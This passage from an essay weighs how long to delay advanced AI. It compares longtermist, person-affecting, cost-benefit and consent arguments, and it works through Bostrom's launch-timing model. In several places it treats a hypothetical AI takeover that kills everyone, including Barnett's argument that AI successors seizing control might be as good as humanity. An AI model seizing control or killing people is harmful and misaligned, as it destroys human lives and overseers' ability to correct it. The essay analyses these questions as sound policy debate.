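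In a footnote he sets aside a fourth reason, that AI itself might end the danger, because the question is too large for the paper. This reason is the most important of the four for a debate about delaying AI. The online reference entry *Time of perils* lists several of the researcher Carl Shulman's reasons for expecting lasting safety. Aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend, could block the threats from misaligned AI and many other threats. It could also make policies permanent, for example by enforcing a treaty against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

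If Shulman is right, safety work is enormously valuable again, but the break-even delay remains short. Suppose that the background risk is 0.2% a year until aligned AI arrives and almost nothing afterwards. The future after AI is now immense, but each year of waiting still carries a 0.2% chance of losing all of it, so reducing the risk from AI by one percentage point still justifies only five years of delay. The larger future increases the benefit of safety work and the expected loss from waiting by the same factor. A delay of millions of years becomes worthwhile again only if the background risk will fall without AI's help or was never high.

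A longtermist need not be sure that the danger will soon pass or that humanity will last a very long time. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if there is almost no chance of ever bringing risk close to zero, which seems overconfident. If someone sees a 1% chance that the danger soon passes by itself and humanity lasts a billion years, and otherwise expects it to last 500 years, the average is about 10 million years. Even though this person thinks the long future very unlikely, avoiding one percentage point of risk is then worth 100,000 years of delay.

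### Small chances of an enormous gain

Many people distrust arguments of that kind, in which an unlikely outcome settles the matter because it is so large. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it requires giving up a guaranteed good for an arbitrarily small chance of a big enough one. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people on average, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die for nothing, and it seems at least permissible to save the thousand. They regard this objection as one of the most plausible ways the case for longtermism might fail.

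They nevertheless lean towards accepting expected value, because the alternatives have strange results too. They describe an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that begins with a guaranteed benefit and offers a series of trades. Each trade makes the chance of winning very slightly lower and the prize much bigger. A person who accepts them all ends up with a tiny chance of a vast prize. To avoid that, she must at some point refuse a slightly lower chance of winning, however much bigger the prize. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and show that it leads to extreme forms of risk aversion.

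The charge of fanaticism weakens if AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill reported that experts tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence at 1–10%, and some more recent estimates are far higher. People take precautions against much smaller risks without being considered fanatical. Cyclists wear helmets, for example, though riding 35 miles carries only about a one-in-a-million chance of death. If a two-year delay lowered the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, it would have a one-in-50 chance of saving everybody.

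The charge of fanaticism, though, depends on how much the delay reduces the risk, and that reduction can be tiny even when the risk is large. On the billion-year calculation, a cut of two parts in a billion justifies two years of delay, and someone who rejects fanaticism has good reason to object. A supporter of delay can't cite a 10% risk to show that the policy is prudent and then defend it with a reduction of two parts in a billion. People who ignore probabilities below one in a million will still accept a long delay for a cut of one percentage point, but no delay for a cut of one in ten million.

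The worry about fanaticism also depends on who is choosing. Greaves and MacAskill suggest, as a cautious lower bound, that a billion dollars of well-aimed spending would have a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, which is about ten times the cyclist's risk. A donor who gives $10,000 towards it has, in proportion, a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting one, so the worry is much stronger for her than for a government. Since governments and very large companies would decide whether to slow AI, the higher probability is the relevant one.

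The calculation can also depend on a small probability of a very large future. When Greaves and MacAskill average over possible futures, the largest ones account for most of the expected lives. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds at least 10³² expected lives. Because a sceptic may want to leave such futures out, Greaves and MacAskill repeat their calculations with 10¹⁴ future lives, an estimate that gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds. On that estimate, asteroid detection and pandemic prevention no longer do more good per dollar than malaria nets, which save about 0.025 lives for each $100. AI safety still does, with the equivalent of 100 lives for each $100. But they admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for this figure, which comes from their own assumptions about the risk and how much of it money can remove.

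Even if the future lasts only a million years, the break-even delay for a one-percentage-point cut in risk is 10,000 years, far longer than anybody proposes to wait. The argument therefore loses very little if it leaves out speculation about galaxies, provided that the cut in risk is large enough to take seriously.

### AI successors

An asteroid that wiped out all complex life would leave nobody to build a civilization, but an AI that killed everyone would still exist. In 2025 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett used this difference to attack what he called the standard case for delaying AI, which he described as combining the astronomical-waste argument with the claim that delay gives people time to make AI safe. He objected that the astronomical-waste argument works for a disaster that destroys all future value, but AIs that took over might settle the galaxy and have good lives there. A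 utilitarian who cares about welfare, whoever has it, has no reason to prefer a galaxy full of humans to an equally happy galaxy full of machines.

He compared a takeover to the way each generation dies and another replaces it. He called the deaths of everybody now alive a moral disaster, but one for present people, who he thought also had a great deal to gain from fast medical progress. In his view, the rest of the standard case was an unstated preference for the human species as such.

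Longtermist theory is not concerned only with the human species. Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth, which would include AIs. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to cover any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. On these definitions, the extinction of *Homo sapiens* is an existential catastrophe only if what follows is much worse than what humanity would have achieved. Barnett was right that the claim that it would be much worse needs an argument. He allowed that a utilitarian might be able to supply one, but said that supporters of delay rarely did.

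One reply in the comments under Barnett's essay was that humans care about many things besides pleasure, and the only guide to those things is humans themselves. Children share their parents' genes and culture, so each generation has much in common with the next. An AI that took power against people's wishes might share almost none of this, and would then fill the universe with things that people have no reason to value. Barnett answered that people disagree with one another, so "human values" are not a single thing, and that AIs will learn from human data. He also thought the reply was circular, and suggested that the argument looks parochial if "human values" is replaced with "North American values".

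Other commenters doubted that AIs would have any welfare to count. Nobody knows whether they will be conscious, or whether an AI that pursues goals has preferences that matter morally. Nate Soares has argued that a takeover would most likely leave a universe with little or no conscious experience. Barnett pointed out that many people who worry about AI also accept theories on which a computer could be conscious, and that arguments about AI takeover already assume that AIs will have goals of their own. That is true, but a chess program also has a goal, in a sense, and few people think switching it off wrongs it.

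A third group appealed to the wishes of people now alive. Most of them want humanity to continue, whereas AIs that don't exist yet don't want anything. A couple who would rather have a baby than a robot do no wrong to the robot they never build. This is the procreation asymmetry again, this time used to defend delay. Barnett replied that people spend most of their money on themselves and their families and save little for distant generations, so their wish for humanity to survive can't be very strong. But hardly anybody can affect humanity's survival by saving money, so their savings reveal little about what they would choose if they could.

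This dispute affects the break-even delay, which is proportional to the share of value that a takeover would destroy. If AI successors would achieve half the value that humanity would have, cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies up to 5 million years of delay instead of 10 million. If they would achieve 99%, it still justifies up to 100,000 years. Uncertainty about the successors also shortens the delay. If they are equally likely to feel nothing or to have a future as good as humanity's, the limit is again 5 million years.

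Showing that AIs *might* carry value on is therefore not enough to defeat the standard case. The far future stops counting in favour of delay only if an AI civilization would be at least as good as a human one on average, so that any chance that it would be worse is offset by a chance that it would be better. Barnett argued for something like this, saying that there was little evidence either way and that people should suspend judgement instead of treating delay as the default.

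There are two reasons to doubt that the uncertainty is so evenly balanced. One commenter noted that the AIs in question would be those willing to seize control by violence. An AI that kills eight billion people has given some evidence of how much it cares about the welfare of others, and it may treat the minds it creates no better. Another commenter observed that researchers could study what AIs want, and whether they feel anything, before handing over the future. If humans stay in charge and find that AIs would make better use of the galaxy, they can still hand it over, but a takeover can't be undone. Barnett replied that humans might never hand it over, and that delay could entrench the worse of the two civilizations. That is a real possibility, but his argument requires some confidence that the human civilization is the worse one.

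His objection is also a problem for Greaves and MacAskill's way of avoiding population ethics. They need conscious AIs to exist after a takeover, so that people who are neutral about creating happy lives still have somebody's welfare to consider. But the more likely those AIs are to be conscious, the more likely their lives are to be worth something. The two positions are compatible only if the AIs would be conscious but much worse off than the beings who would otherwise have lived. That could happen, but it is a narrower claim than most people make when they say that AI could end everything.

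### Premises that can go

Bostrom concluded that even the slightest cut in existential risk outweighs any realistic delay. This conclusion fails if there is a positive rate of pure time preference, or a substantial background risk that only AI would remove. It doesn't depend on settling other galaxies or creating digital minds, and it still holds if AI successors would achieve most, but not all, of what humanity would have. It also requires that possible people count, except where a takeover leaves behind a large population of conscious beings with worse lives. Finally, because it covers even the slightest cut in risk, it requires expected value to hold for very small probabilities.

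A supporter of slowing AI for a few years can concede much more. With pure time preference of 1% a year, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points. With a background risk of 0.2% a year, less than half a point is enough. If only people now alive count, and AI would have saved all of them from death, the delay must lower the risk by about one and a half points. Somebody who makes all three concessions needs roughly four points, or two for each year of waiting. At that rate, the 35-point fall in the AI Futures Project's illustration would still justify more than a decade of delay, even without longtermist premises. But two points a year is far more than Bostrom's one part in a billion, and a delay that makes AI only slightly safer would not meet that standard, however large the future might be.

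## People who would die during the delay

The island patient who would have died in year 7 had a real complaint about waiting, because the delay meant he would never get the cure. A woman who dies of heart failure in the second year of a three-year delay to AI has the same complaint.

Someone can believe that AI is dangerous and that future people matter, and still raise this objection. They need only hold that curing one person in 2036 doesn't make up for another person's death in 2033, which contradicts premise 4. How much the objection should count depends on how many people would die before the delayed cures arrived, what AI would have given them, and what they stood to lose if developers hurried.

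### Bostrom on people already alive

Bostrom raised the objection in the last part of "Astronomical Waste". He had concluded that a utilitarian should put safety before speed, and he then asked what follows for somebody whose obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist. He thought it overconfident to put the chance below 1% that a breakthrough, such as a halt to ageing, would let some existing people live long enough to enjoy the resources of space. Even a 1% chance matters a great deal if the benefit is big enough, but he wasn't sure that it is. He observed that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money, so extra resources may soon stop adding to a person's welfare. But advanced technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and Bostrom saw no clear reason why the value of those should level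 off.

A person-affecting utilitarian wants humanity to survive, but she also wants the people now alive to live to see the benefits, and these aims can conflict. For her, Bostrom wrote, "it is crucial that extant people be saved", and this should lead her to emphasize speed. When speed and safety conflict, she must weigh deaths from old age against deaths in a catastrophe, whereas a total utilitarian always chooses safety. Bostrom's paper, on which the deferral reply is based, therefore also contains the main exception to it.

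Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the exception more explicit. He assesses faster progress in computer hardware from both standpoints. From the impersonal standpoint, he considers it probably bad, because it leaves less time to learn how to control superintelligent machines. From the person-affecting standpoint, he thinks it seems desirable, because almost everyone now alive will otherwise be dead within a century, and a better chance of living to see superintelligence probably outweighs any added existential risk. He also quotes a blog commenter who wants technology to go faster and sees no reason to care about the world after death, and he fears that many people share this view.

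However, *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, argues that once specific technologies offer even a modest chance of greatly extending life, people who prioritize those alive today should again worry about catastrophe. A 50-year-old who expects to die at 80 would lose 30 years in a catastrophe. If medicine already gave her a fair chance of reaching 150, she would have far more to lose, and she would be less likely to die during a delay of a few years.

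### Deaths per year as an exchange rate

If only people now alive count, a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction is worth about 1.3 years of delay, because 0.76% of them die each year. On the impersonal view, the same cut is worth 10 million years. The 1.3-year figure assumes that superintelligence would end all death. If it would prevent only half of all deaths, the cut is worth 2.6 years, and if it would prevent a tenth, 13 years. Slow clinical trials make less difference than one might expect, because delaying the AI also delays the trials.

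In one of several short comments about people now alive, Matthew Barnett, whose essay on AI successors came up earlier, estimated that setting medicine back by a decade could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people. At the present rate, about 620 million people die in a decade and a billion deaths would take 16 years, but his argument barely depends on the difference.

The death rate among people now alive rises over a longer delay, because they grow older. In a debate on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, one participant posted a table generated by ChatGPT, in which 8% of today's population will be dead in ten years, 25% in twenty, 49% in thirty and 86% in fifty. The participant concluded that if building AI safely took 50 years or more, most people now alive would be dead by then, so anyone who gives no weight to future people should probably have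 rushed, provided that rushing was less than 50% likely to cause extinction. The participant did care about future people, and wanted to show how much the case for slowing AI depends on giving them weight.

The later figures in that table look too high. They imply about two billion deaths between years 20 and 30, or 200 million a year, which is over three times today's number. If annual deaths instead rose steadily from 62 million to 100 million over thirty years, about 30% of the people now alive would have died by the end, and half would have died after around 45 years. The participant's point about a 50-year wait still holds, because as many people now alive would die during a 45-year delay as would be expected to die from a 50% chance of extinction.

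#### The 1% rule

Under a rule of thumb from the same debate, which is close to the 0.76% figure, slowing AI is worthwhile only if each year of waiting lowers the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. The participant with the table objected that anyone who followed this rule consistently would probably cause extinction within a century. A 1% risk every year does leave only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred years. A second participant replied that nobody would face the choice every year, because people build superintelligence once and few trades between extinction and longer lives remain afterwards. That seems right for AI, but the objection would still apply to anyone who used the rule for every dangerous new technology.

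The second participant also thought the rule requires much more caution than the world is likely to show, and put the chance that the world would do nearly as much as it requires at about 7%. Waiting about ten years before building AI far above the human level would probably pass the test, especially if people used weaker AI, under tight control, to reduce deaths in the meantime. The rule would not support the much longer pause that Yudkowsky and Soares's institute often discusses.

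### An 80-year-old, a 20-year-old and a person not yet conceived

An average doesn't show who would bear the loss from a delay. Suppose that launching superintelligence now has a 20% chance of killing everybody, that a five-year delay would lower this to 15%, and that AI will end death from disease and ageing if it goes well. Suppose also that the chance of dying within five years is 30% for an 80-year-old and 0.5% for a 20-year-old, which is roughly right for the United States.

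| Chance of living to enjoy the benefits | Launch now | Launch in five years |
|---|---|---|
| An 80-year-old | 80% | 60% |
| A 20-year-old | 80% | 85% |
| The average person now alive | 80% | 82% |

Safety work alone could not make this delay worthwhile for the 80-year-old. Even if it removed the danger altogether, she would have only a 70% chance of living until the launch, compared with an 80% chance of surviving a launch today. But the delay also protects her from AI while it lasts. That protection might be worth more to her than the cure if she expected AI to add only a year or two to her life, but not if she expected decades of restored health.

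A 20-year-old has almost nothing to lose by waiting. A five-year delay would benefit him if it lowered the risk from AI by as little as half a percentage point. An 80-year-old's interests are so different that people now alive don't really share a preference about when advanced AI should arrive, and anyone who claims to speak for them has to decide how to combine their interests.

On the narrow person-affecting view, a person not yet conceived has no complaint about whichever launch date people choose. She never exists if an early launch kills everyone, and she may exist only because of the delay if it changes when her parents meet, as in Parfit's non-identity problem. In 2003, Bostrom allowed an exception for fetuses and fertilized eggs, since they may become people whose lives our choices affect.

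Children conceived during the delay are a harder case. A boy born in its third year would be about two at the launch, and would then face a 15% chance of dying in a catastrophe. One LessWrong participant had assumed that people who care only about the living would also care about children born over the next 20 years, but then noticed that this already means caring about future people. Another replied that failing to create somebody seems different from waiting until he is born and then killing him. If events set in motion today wiped out humanity in 2035, one might count as victims only the people alive both now and in 2035, everybody alive in 2035, or everybody alive in 2035 and the descendants they would have had. The commenter guessed that the first view was the rarest.

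Counting the boy can also weaken the case for waiting. About 650 million children will be born in the next five years if nothing goes wrong. If developers launch now and everyone dies, those children never exist, and someone who is neutral about creating people counts no loss. If developers wait, the children are born and then face the 15% risk, which means almost 100 million deaths on average. In the example, waiting saves about 145 million of the people now alive, so it is still better, but by much less. A person who finds it strange to count the children's births against the delay is probably not neutral about creating people.

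### Catastrophe kills the living too

People who put the living first also have a reason to fear AI, because a catastrophe would kill those alive today. Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, thought advocates should start with this point. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave AI a 10% chance of transforming the world by 2031 and 50% by 2052. He told readers under about 50 that, on this timeline, AI that doesn't share human aims might kill them and everyone they know. He thought asking people to care about the year 30,000 was an inefficient way to interest them in something that could kill them soon.

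Nanda (2022), in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, made a similar case to effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers. He argued that a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in his lifetime, and a 0.1% chance of one from biological threats, are enough to justify most of what the movement does about them. Nanda works on AI safety but is not a longtermist. He is highly sceptical of total utilitarianism and gives people alive today much higher priority than those in the distant future, but he found that these disagreements made basically no important difference to what he does.

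Alexander and Nanda were both writing about what to fund and work on, and their conclusion doesn't carry over to slowing AI down. A donor who funds safety research takes money from some other charity but doesn't delay anyone's cure. Slowing AI does, and people alive today would die waiting, so if only their lives count, a small risk justifies very little delay. Alexander calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which good charities could save for about $30 million. At 170,000 deaths a day, 7,000 people die in about an hour. If Nanda's 1% were the whole risk and a delay removed all of it, the delay could last 16 months before it did present people more harm than good.

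In a comment on Alexander's essay, William MacAskill suggested that persuading people who aren't longtermists that AI is hugely important could turn them into accelerationists. They might notice how good AI could be for them personally and decide that the risk was small by comparison. He described this view as common in Silicon Valley, and it is close to what Bostrom had written about the person-affecting standpoint eight years earlier. MacAskill was inclined to promote longtermism, because advocates who teach people only the means and not the goal can't rely on them once circumstances change.

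The appeal to present lives is much stronger if the risk is high. One LessWrong commenter imagined that building AI would kill 70% of people on average and that waiting would never make it safer. The commenter thought a typical person who cared only about the living would then delay it indefinitely, and might do the same at any risk above 5–20%. This is a guess about ordinary caution, and someone who maximized expected years of life would accept much more danger for a chance to live for centuries. The difference comes from how much people value extra years, which is the issue in Bostrom's question about Bill Gates. If a person values a thousand years of life only a little more than the 60 she already expects, she has little reason to risk those 60.

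Somebody else asked Barnett whether a five-year pause would be worthwhile even if it only postponed the danger by five years. He agreed that postponing an asteroid would be worthwhile, since an asteroid has no benefits. But he said that delaying AI would also delay its medical benefits, and gave the example of elderly relatives we would like to live longer.

Some of these deaths could be prevented during a delay, though. Another commenter proposed moving the AI industry's spending, then about $200 billion a year, to research on ageing, which received less than $10 billion. The reply was that humanity isn't very good at turning money into medical progress on demand, and that AI would probably do better. That may well be true, but the research could be useful even if AI would achieve more. If ordinary medicine and existing AI systems cut deaths by a fifth during a delay, a one-percentage-point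 cut in risk would be worth waiting 20 months for, instead of 16.

### Cost-benefit analysis

The amount governments spend to prevent deaths makes existential risk look badly neglected. US agencies spend up to $4 million to save one citizen's life, according to the summary of a podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021). At that rate, the death of every American would be a loss of $1,300 trillion, and lowering the chance of that by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $1.3 trillion, without counting anyone unborn. Shulman, who later developed the argument with the philosopher Elliott Thornley, concluded that work on existential risk passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

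Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated the cost of saving a year of life among people already alive by reducing extinction risk. He took a world population of 7.6 billion with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years. If everybody died tomorrow, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. He then assumed that the risk of extinction was 1% over the century, or 0.01% a year, and that a billion dollars could remove a hundredth of one year's risk. That gives a one-in-a-million chance of saving 247 billion years, or 247,000 years on average, at about $4,000 per year of life. His full model, which allows for uncertainty in the inputs, gave an average of $9,200 and a range from $1,500 to $26,000. He thought this compared poorly with the best global health charities but well with what rich countries pay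 for extra healthcare.

Other estimates are far more favourable. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* counts current lives only and puts the cost of saving one through AI safety at $375, against $4,500 for charities that hand out bed nets. Lewis's average is about $300,000 for a life with 32.5 years remaining, which is 800 times as much. Nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars removes, and the estimates mostly reflect each person's assumptions about that and about the size of the danger. The essay also puts an equivalent benefit from animal welfare work at $450, so even its lower figure doesn't place AI safety far ahead of everything else. It concludes that strongly prioritizing existential risk may depend on caring about future people.

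The same cost-benefit method can justify spending trillions of dollars on safety, but only about a year of delay for each percentage point cut from the risk of extinction. About three million Americans die each year. At $4 million per life, a year's delay of a technology that would have saved them all costs $12 trillion, while a one-point cut in extinction risk is worth $13 trillion, or about 13 months of delay. Counting deaths gives almost the same answer, because the price of a life appears on both sides and cancels.

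A health economist would probably count years of life instead of deaths, which favours waiting. One percent of Lewis's 247 billion years is about 2.5 billion. If each of the 62 million people who die in a year would have gained ten more years from AI's cures, a year's delay loses 620 million years of life. The one-point cut then makes up for about four years of delay. The 16-month figure assumes that AI would do far more than medicine ever has, and people who doubt that it would end ageing have less reason to hurry.

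### Children and humanity's survival

A person who puts the living first can still care about others. Suppose the 80-year-old has five grandchildren aged about 20. The five-year delay lowers her chance of reaching the benefits by about 20 percentage points and raises each grandchild's by nearly five. If she cares about each of them as much as about herself, she should want to wait, because their gains add up to about 23 points. The grandchildren will agree if they care about her and one another as much as about themselves, since all six would then want the greatest total benefit for the family.

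Taking account of living people's mutual concern leads back to counting lives. According to Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Bostrom's 2026 paper uses similar reasoning to set such concern aside, because if one person cares for another, the other mostly cares back. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects that this covers only people alive today, and he cares about future generations as well. He also thinks the calculations misjudge what ordinary people want. He expects that most, if asked, would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. This is a guess, and a later section covers what surveys have found.

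A person-affecting view can count existing people's wish for humanity to carry on without counting future people themselves, but it is hard to say how much weight that wish should have. Barnett debated this at length on LessWrong with an opponent who put the common-sense threshold for waiting at about 0.1 percentage points of risk per year. The opponent argued that people care more about their children growing up, and about humanity having at least several more generations, than about defeating ageing. Another participant thought that no government would accept even a 0.1% risk of extinction to have advanced AI a year sooner, and suggested 0.01%.

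| Cut in risk needed for each year of waiting | Where the figure comes from | Delay worth accepting for one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | The rule debated on LessWrong, and Barnett's view of common sense | About 1 year |
| 0.76 points | Deaths among people now alive | 1.3 years |
| 0.1 points | The opponent's view of common sense | 10 years |
| 0.01 points | A guess at what societies would endorse | 100 years |
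| One part in a billion | "Astronomical Waste" | 10 million years |

Barnett thought common sense was nearer to 1%, judging by how people behave. He pointed out that societies spend enormous sums on healthcare and hardly anything on preventing extinction, that governments run up debt, and that birth rates are falling. His opponent answered that by this test people don't care about ageing either, since research on it gets even less money than preventing catastrophes. Barnett replied that much of medicine fights ageing under other names, as campaigns against smoking did, and his opponent mostly accepted this.

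Health spending shows that people will pay for existing treatments at risks they roughly understand, but not what chance of everybody's death they would accept for treatments nobody has invented yet. The opponent's guess about age seems more useful. People might say that the death of a child or young adult matters five to ten times as much as the death of an old person who might otherwise have lived to 130. Most people who die in a given year are old, whereas a catastrophe would kill everybody's children at once. If a typical death during a delay counts a fifth as much as a typical death in a catastrophe, the one-point cut in risk is worth more than six years of delay.

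### Consent

Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Patients decide whether to have surgery, but Häggström complains that Bostrom leaves consent out altogether. He argues that developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's people before building superintelligence. He doesn't ask for unanimity, because that would amount to a complete ban.

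The argument from consent depends on estimates of the risk, though less obviously than the other arguments do. A company that believes the danger is only 2% still has no permission to expose eight billion people to it, which may suggest that the estimate is irrelevant. But people impose small risks on one another all the time without asking permission, for instance by driving. The demand for consent is persuasive here because the risk is large and falls on everyone.

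The 80-year-old can make the same argument against delay. She would choose the operation, and the delay stops her from having it. If a majority votes to wait, she dies under a policy she rejected, as her grandson might if a majority voted to launch. Barnett adds that enforcing a pause would subject people to a good deal of coercion and surveillance. Unlike a launch that goes wrong, a vote to wait can be reversed the next year, but that makes little difference to those who die in the meantime.

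Consent provides a procedure for choosing when to go ahead, and it might not favour safety. If most people in the world understood the danger and voted to go ahead at a 15% risk, Häggström's condition would no longer rule it out.

### Whether withholding a cure harms the patient

One reply to the 80-year-old is that a launch that goes wrong would kill people, while a delay would only fail to save them, and most people think killing is worse. Barnett disputed this description of delay in another LessWrong exchange, after writing that a pause would probably cause grave harm to billions. He argued that if he gets cancer and someone prevents the cure from being developed before the cancer kills him, that person has harmed him, and that calling it a forgone benefit makes no difference because he is dead either way.

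Barnett's critic pointed out that a cancer patient sues the factory whose chemicals gave him cancer, not the scientist who retired a year before discovering the cure or the agency that turned down the scientist's grant. Barnett replied that a gunman who stops a surgeon from saving a patient has harmed the patient, and that a government does the same when it forcibly stops companies from speeding up medicine. A scientist who retires, he argued, has merely declined to help.

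The critic replied that force doesn't make the difference. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms the patient, though nobody forced anyone. If somebody forces a scientist to retire, the scientist is the victim, and the people whom later discoveries might have cured still can't sue. Barnett thought the law was irrelevant, because what matters is whether the death is a harm we should try to prevent.

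The critic then conceded that the person who dies suffers a harm, but argued that the disease is responsible for it and that saying regulation "would cause grave harm" shifts the blame to the regulators. People demand more justification for a policy that harms someone than for one that fails to prevent a harm. The critic suggested saying instead that regulation has a cost in human lives, and noted that Bostrom himself writes of costs.

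The gunman is the better comparison for a legal ban, since companies would be trying to build the technology and the state would be stopping them. But the surgeon has a patient on the table and knows how to save him, whereas nobody yet knows how to make the cures a ban would delay. The comparison also leaves out the reason for the ban. If an inspector closes a hospital because a gas leak could destroy the whole street, some patients may die for lack of an operation, but few people would say the inspector had wronged them unless there was no leak. Another commenter made much the same point to Barnett, who agreed that his case for speed depends in large part on the risk being low. He added that he would reject the longtermist argument even if the risk were higher, because under it the lives of billions of people alive today count for almost nothing.

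The distinction between harming and failing to help tends to favour waiting, even among people who count only the living. A developer whose AI kills everybody has caused those deaths, like the factory. If causing a death counts twice as much as failing to prevent one, the one-point cut is worth 2.6 years of delay instead of 1.3. But if a ban also counts as causing deaths, as Barnett believes, the figure returns to 1.3 years.

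### How long the living should wait

All these versions of the reply work only if a delay removes a lot of risk quickly. Barnett thinks even a long, well-timed delay would reduce existential risk only by a tiny amount. He suspected that this factual question was at the core of his disagreement with an opponent on LessWrong, who thought a well-timed five-year pause or slowdown could halve the risk. If that is right, and we count only people alive today, the five-year delay saves more lives than it loses when the initial risk is above about 7%.

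Later years of waiting usually reduce the risk by less than earlier ones. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and halves every five years, while 0.76% of today's population dies each year and AI would have saved them all.

| Length of delay | Risk at launch | People now alive who reach the launch | People now alive who survive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| 5 years | 10% | 96% | 87% |
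| 10 years | 5% | 92% | 88% |
| 15 years | 2.5% | 89% | 86% |
| 30 years | 0.3% | 77% | 77% |

Delaying the launch by five years saves many people alive today, and delaying it by another five saves a few more. Beyond ten years, further delay leads to more deaths among them than it prevents. After a 30-year delay the launch is almost perfectly safe, but fewer people alive today survive than if developers had launched immediately. The rows for longer delays also underestimate deaths during the wait, because the death rate rises as a population ages.

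A higher starting risk justifies a longer wait. If the risk today were 90% and halved at the same rate, the most people alive today would survive if the launch came after about 20 years. They would have reason to wait indefinitely only if safety research stalled while the risk was still so high that they were better off without a launch.

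## Models of how long people now alive should wait

The calculation at the end of the last section put the best launch date for people now alive about ten years away, given a risk of 20% that halves every five years. The formula in Bostrom's 2026 working paper puts it about two years away for the same risk. Nearly all of the gap comes from the different death rates used in the two calculations.

In the paper, Bostrom leaves out future generations and what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the idea that we live in a simulation. He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it, then adds complications one at a time.

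### Now or never

Bostrom assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes, medicine will hold everybody's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy when

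(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. At 97%, three people in a hundred can expect 1,400 years and the rest get none, which averages 42 years per person.

The tolerable risk depends heavily on how much AI would achieve. If it raised the average from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the limit would be 67%. So someone who agrees with Irving that the danger is about 50% and expects AI to add 20 years of ordinary life should refuse to launch.

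The 97% figure is the best-known number in the paper, but it applies to proposals to ban AI permanently. The deferral reply recommends launching later, so Bostrom needs a different model to assess it.

### The best launch date

In the timing model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying of other causes. The wait that gives people now alive the longest life expectancy is

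***t**** = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where

- *t** is the number of years to wait;
- *p*₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everybody;
- *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks that chance (if it removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so 10% a year gives about 0.105);
- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5%;
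- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.07%;
- ln is the natural logarithm.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once.

The formula comes from weighing one more year of waiting. Suppose the risk has fallen to *p*. Another year lowers it by about *r* × *p*. The year also gives each person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, which loses her the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is *m*₀(1 − *p*). Against that, she has one more year of ordinary life, which is worth 1/1,400 of the prize, or *m*₁. The gains and losses balance when

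*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

In the model, if safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%. If the risk starts at 5%, they should launch now. If it starts at 20%, they should wait about 0.7 years, and if it starts at 50%, about 9.4 years. The risk at launch is the same in the last two cases, and the higher starting risk only makes the wait longer.

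Slower progress on safety justifies a longer wait only up to a point. With an initial risk of 50%, people should wait 3.9 years if the risk halves every year and 9.4 years if it falls by a tenth every year. If it falls by only 1% a year, they should launch immediately, because the risk would fall too little before they died. Very long waits make sense in this model only when the initial risk is extremely high and progress is slow.

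Replacing the 1,400 years with a million would hardly change the wait, which at a 20% risk falls from 0.7 years to 0.4. Once the gain is very large, the wait depends almost entirely on the chance of living to receive it. A commenter on LessWrong had called the 1,400 years arbitrary and thought that a million would produce an immediate launch in nearly every case. The wait is longer when the gain is much smaller. If AI would raise the average from 40 years to 60, the wait at a 20% risk is about 11 years.

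### How fast people die in the model

Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is about three times the real rate of 0.76%. He chose it because a constant 2.5% gives people an average of 40 more years of life. But a constant rate gives children the same risk of dying each year as their grandparents. In the model, 22% of people alive today die within ten years. The true figure will be about 8%, so the model makes waiting look worse than it is.

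The table checks this assumption with figures calculated for this report, not taken from Bostrom's paper. The calculation keeps his formula and the 10% yearly fall in risk, and changes only the death rate.

| Risk if AI launched today | Bostrom's 2.5% a year | A constant 0.76% a year | Deaths rising from 62 to 100 million a year over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
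| 20% | 0.7 years | 11 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 20 years | 16 years |

A constant death rate of 0.76% a year has the opposite fault, because it implies that people would live another 132 years on average. The last column, which accounts for the ageing of today's population, is probably the most realistic of the three. In that column, a wait of eight months becomes one of nine years, without any weight given to future generations. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% still has no reason to wait.

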